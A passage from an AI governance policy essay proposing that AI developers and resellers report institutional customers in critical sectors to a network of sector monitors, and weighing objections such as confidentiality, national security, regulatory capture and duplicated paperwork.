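Usage is a poor measure of dependence. A hospital might send a million requests a month to summarise letters and a thousand to detect sepsis. The second use is 0.1% of the traffic but is probably more important. Cloud companies that resell models would have to report usage too, or many customers would be missing. Nobody can count copies of an open-weight model from these reports.

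The reports would be most useful as a check on other records. If developers and resellers report 60 hospitals as customers and the health authority's map shows 35, at least 25 are missing from the map. The authority could ask for their names and find out what they use the model for. Developers and resellers could therefore be required to report only the number of institutional customers in each critical sector, by model, every quarter, and to give the sector's authority names on request.

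A network of sector monitors with this duty on developers is the best place to start. It needs a small central office to combine the figures, and one named official who must respond to them. If the office repeatedly finds dangers that no authority has the power to reduce, the case for a larger body will be much stronger.

### Objections

Companies will object that customer lists and contracts are confidential, which is a good reason to limit what monitors share. The network mainly needs supplier names and totals. For example, the bank supervisor can report that a model supports 18% of card payments without naming a bank. A total can still reveal one company's data when a sector is small, such as when a region has only one grid operator. The office could publish only national totals and let a few authorised staff see regional ones.

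National security concerns are harder to deal with, because a complete map of dependencies would show an attacker which company to hit and a foreign government which supplier to pressure. Authorities can reduce this danger by keeping the names of institutions in separate sector databases and storing only totals centrally, though the totals alone would still identify the most important suppliers. But the EU and Britain already publish lists of critical companies, and an attacker can guess most of the rest, so the greater danger is probably that an attacker has put the map together and the authorities haven't.

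A classified assessment like the one Easterly proposes may protect intelligence sources, but a hospital manager cannot act on a document she is not allowed to read. Each classified warning should therefore have a short public version with instructions for the affected institutions.

A monitor may start to serve the companies it watches, which is known as capture. The risk is serious because so many people who understand frontier models work for their developers or hope to. Voluntary access adds to the risk, because an institute that publishes an embarrassing result may worry about getting the next model late. A legal right to test models and see records would remove some of that pressure. Governments could also make a monitor's staff wait before joining a company they have examined, and publish any case in which a developer refused access. DORA's examination teams combine staff from several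 authorities, so a supplier would have to win over more than one authority.

The complaint about duplicated work is often justified. A bank in the EU may describe the same AI supplier in its register of contracts, a supervisory questionnaire, an incident report and a survey. The Financial Stability Board notes that sharing information between authorities can reduce such duplication. If 500 firms each fill in three overlapping 20-hour questionnaires, replacing them with one 20-hour form would save 20,000 hours. Suppliers that both the EU and Britain oversee could run one recovery test and give the results to both. Before adding a question about AI, an authority should check whether another one already has the answer, and it should drop any question whose answers nobody has used.
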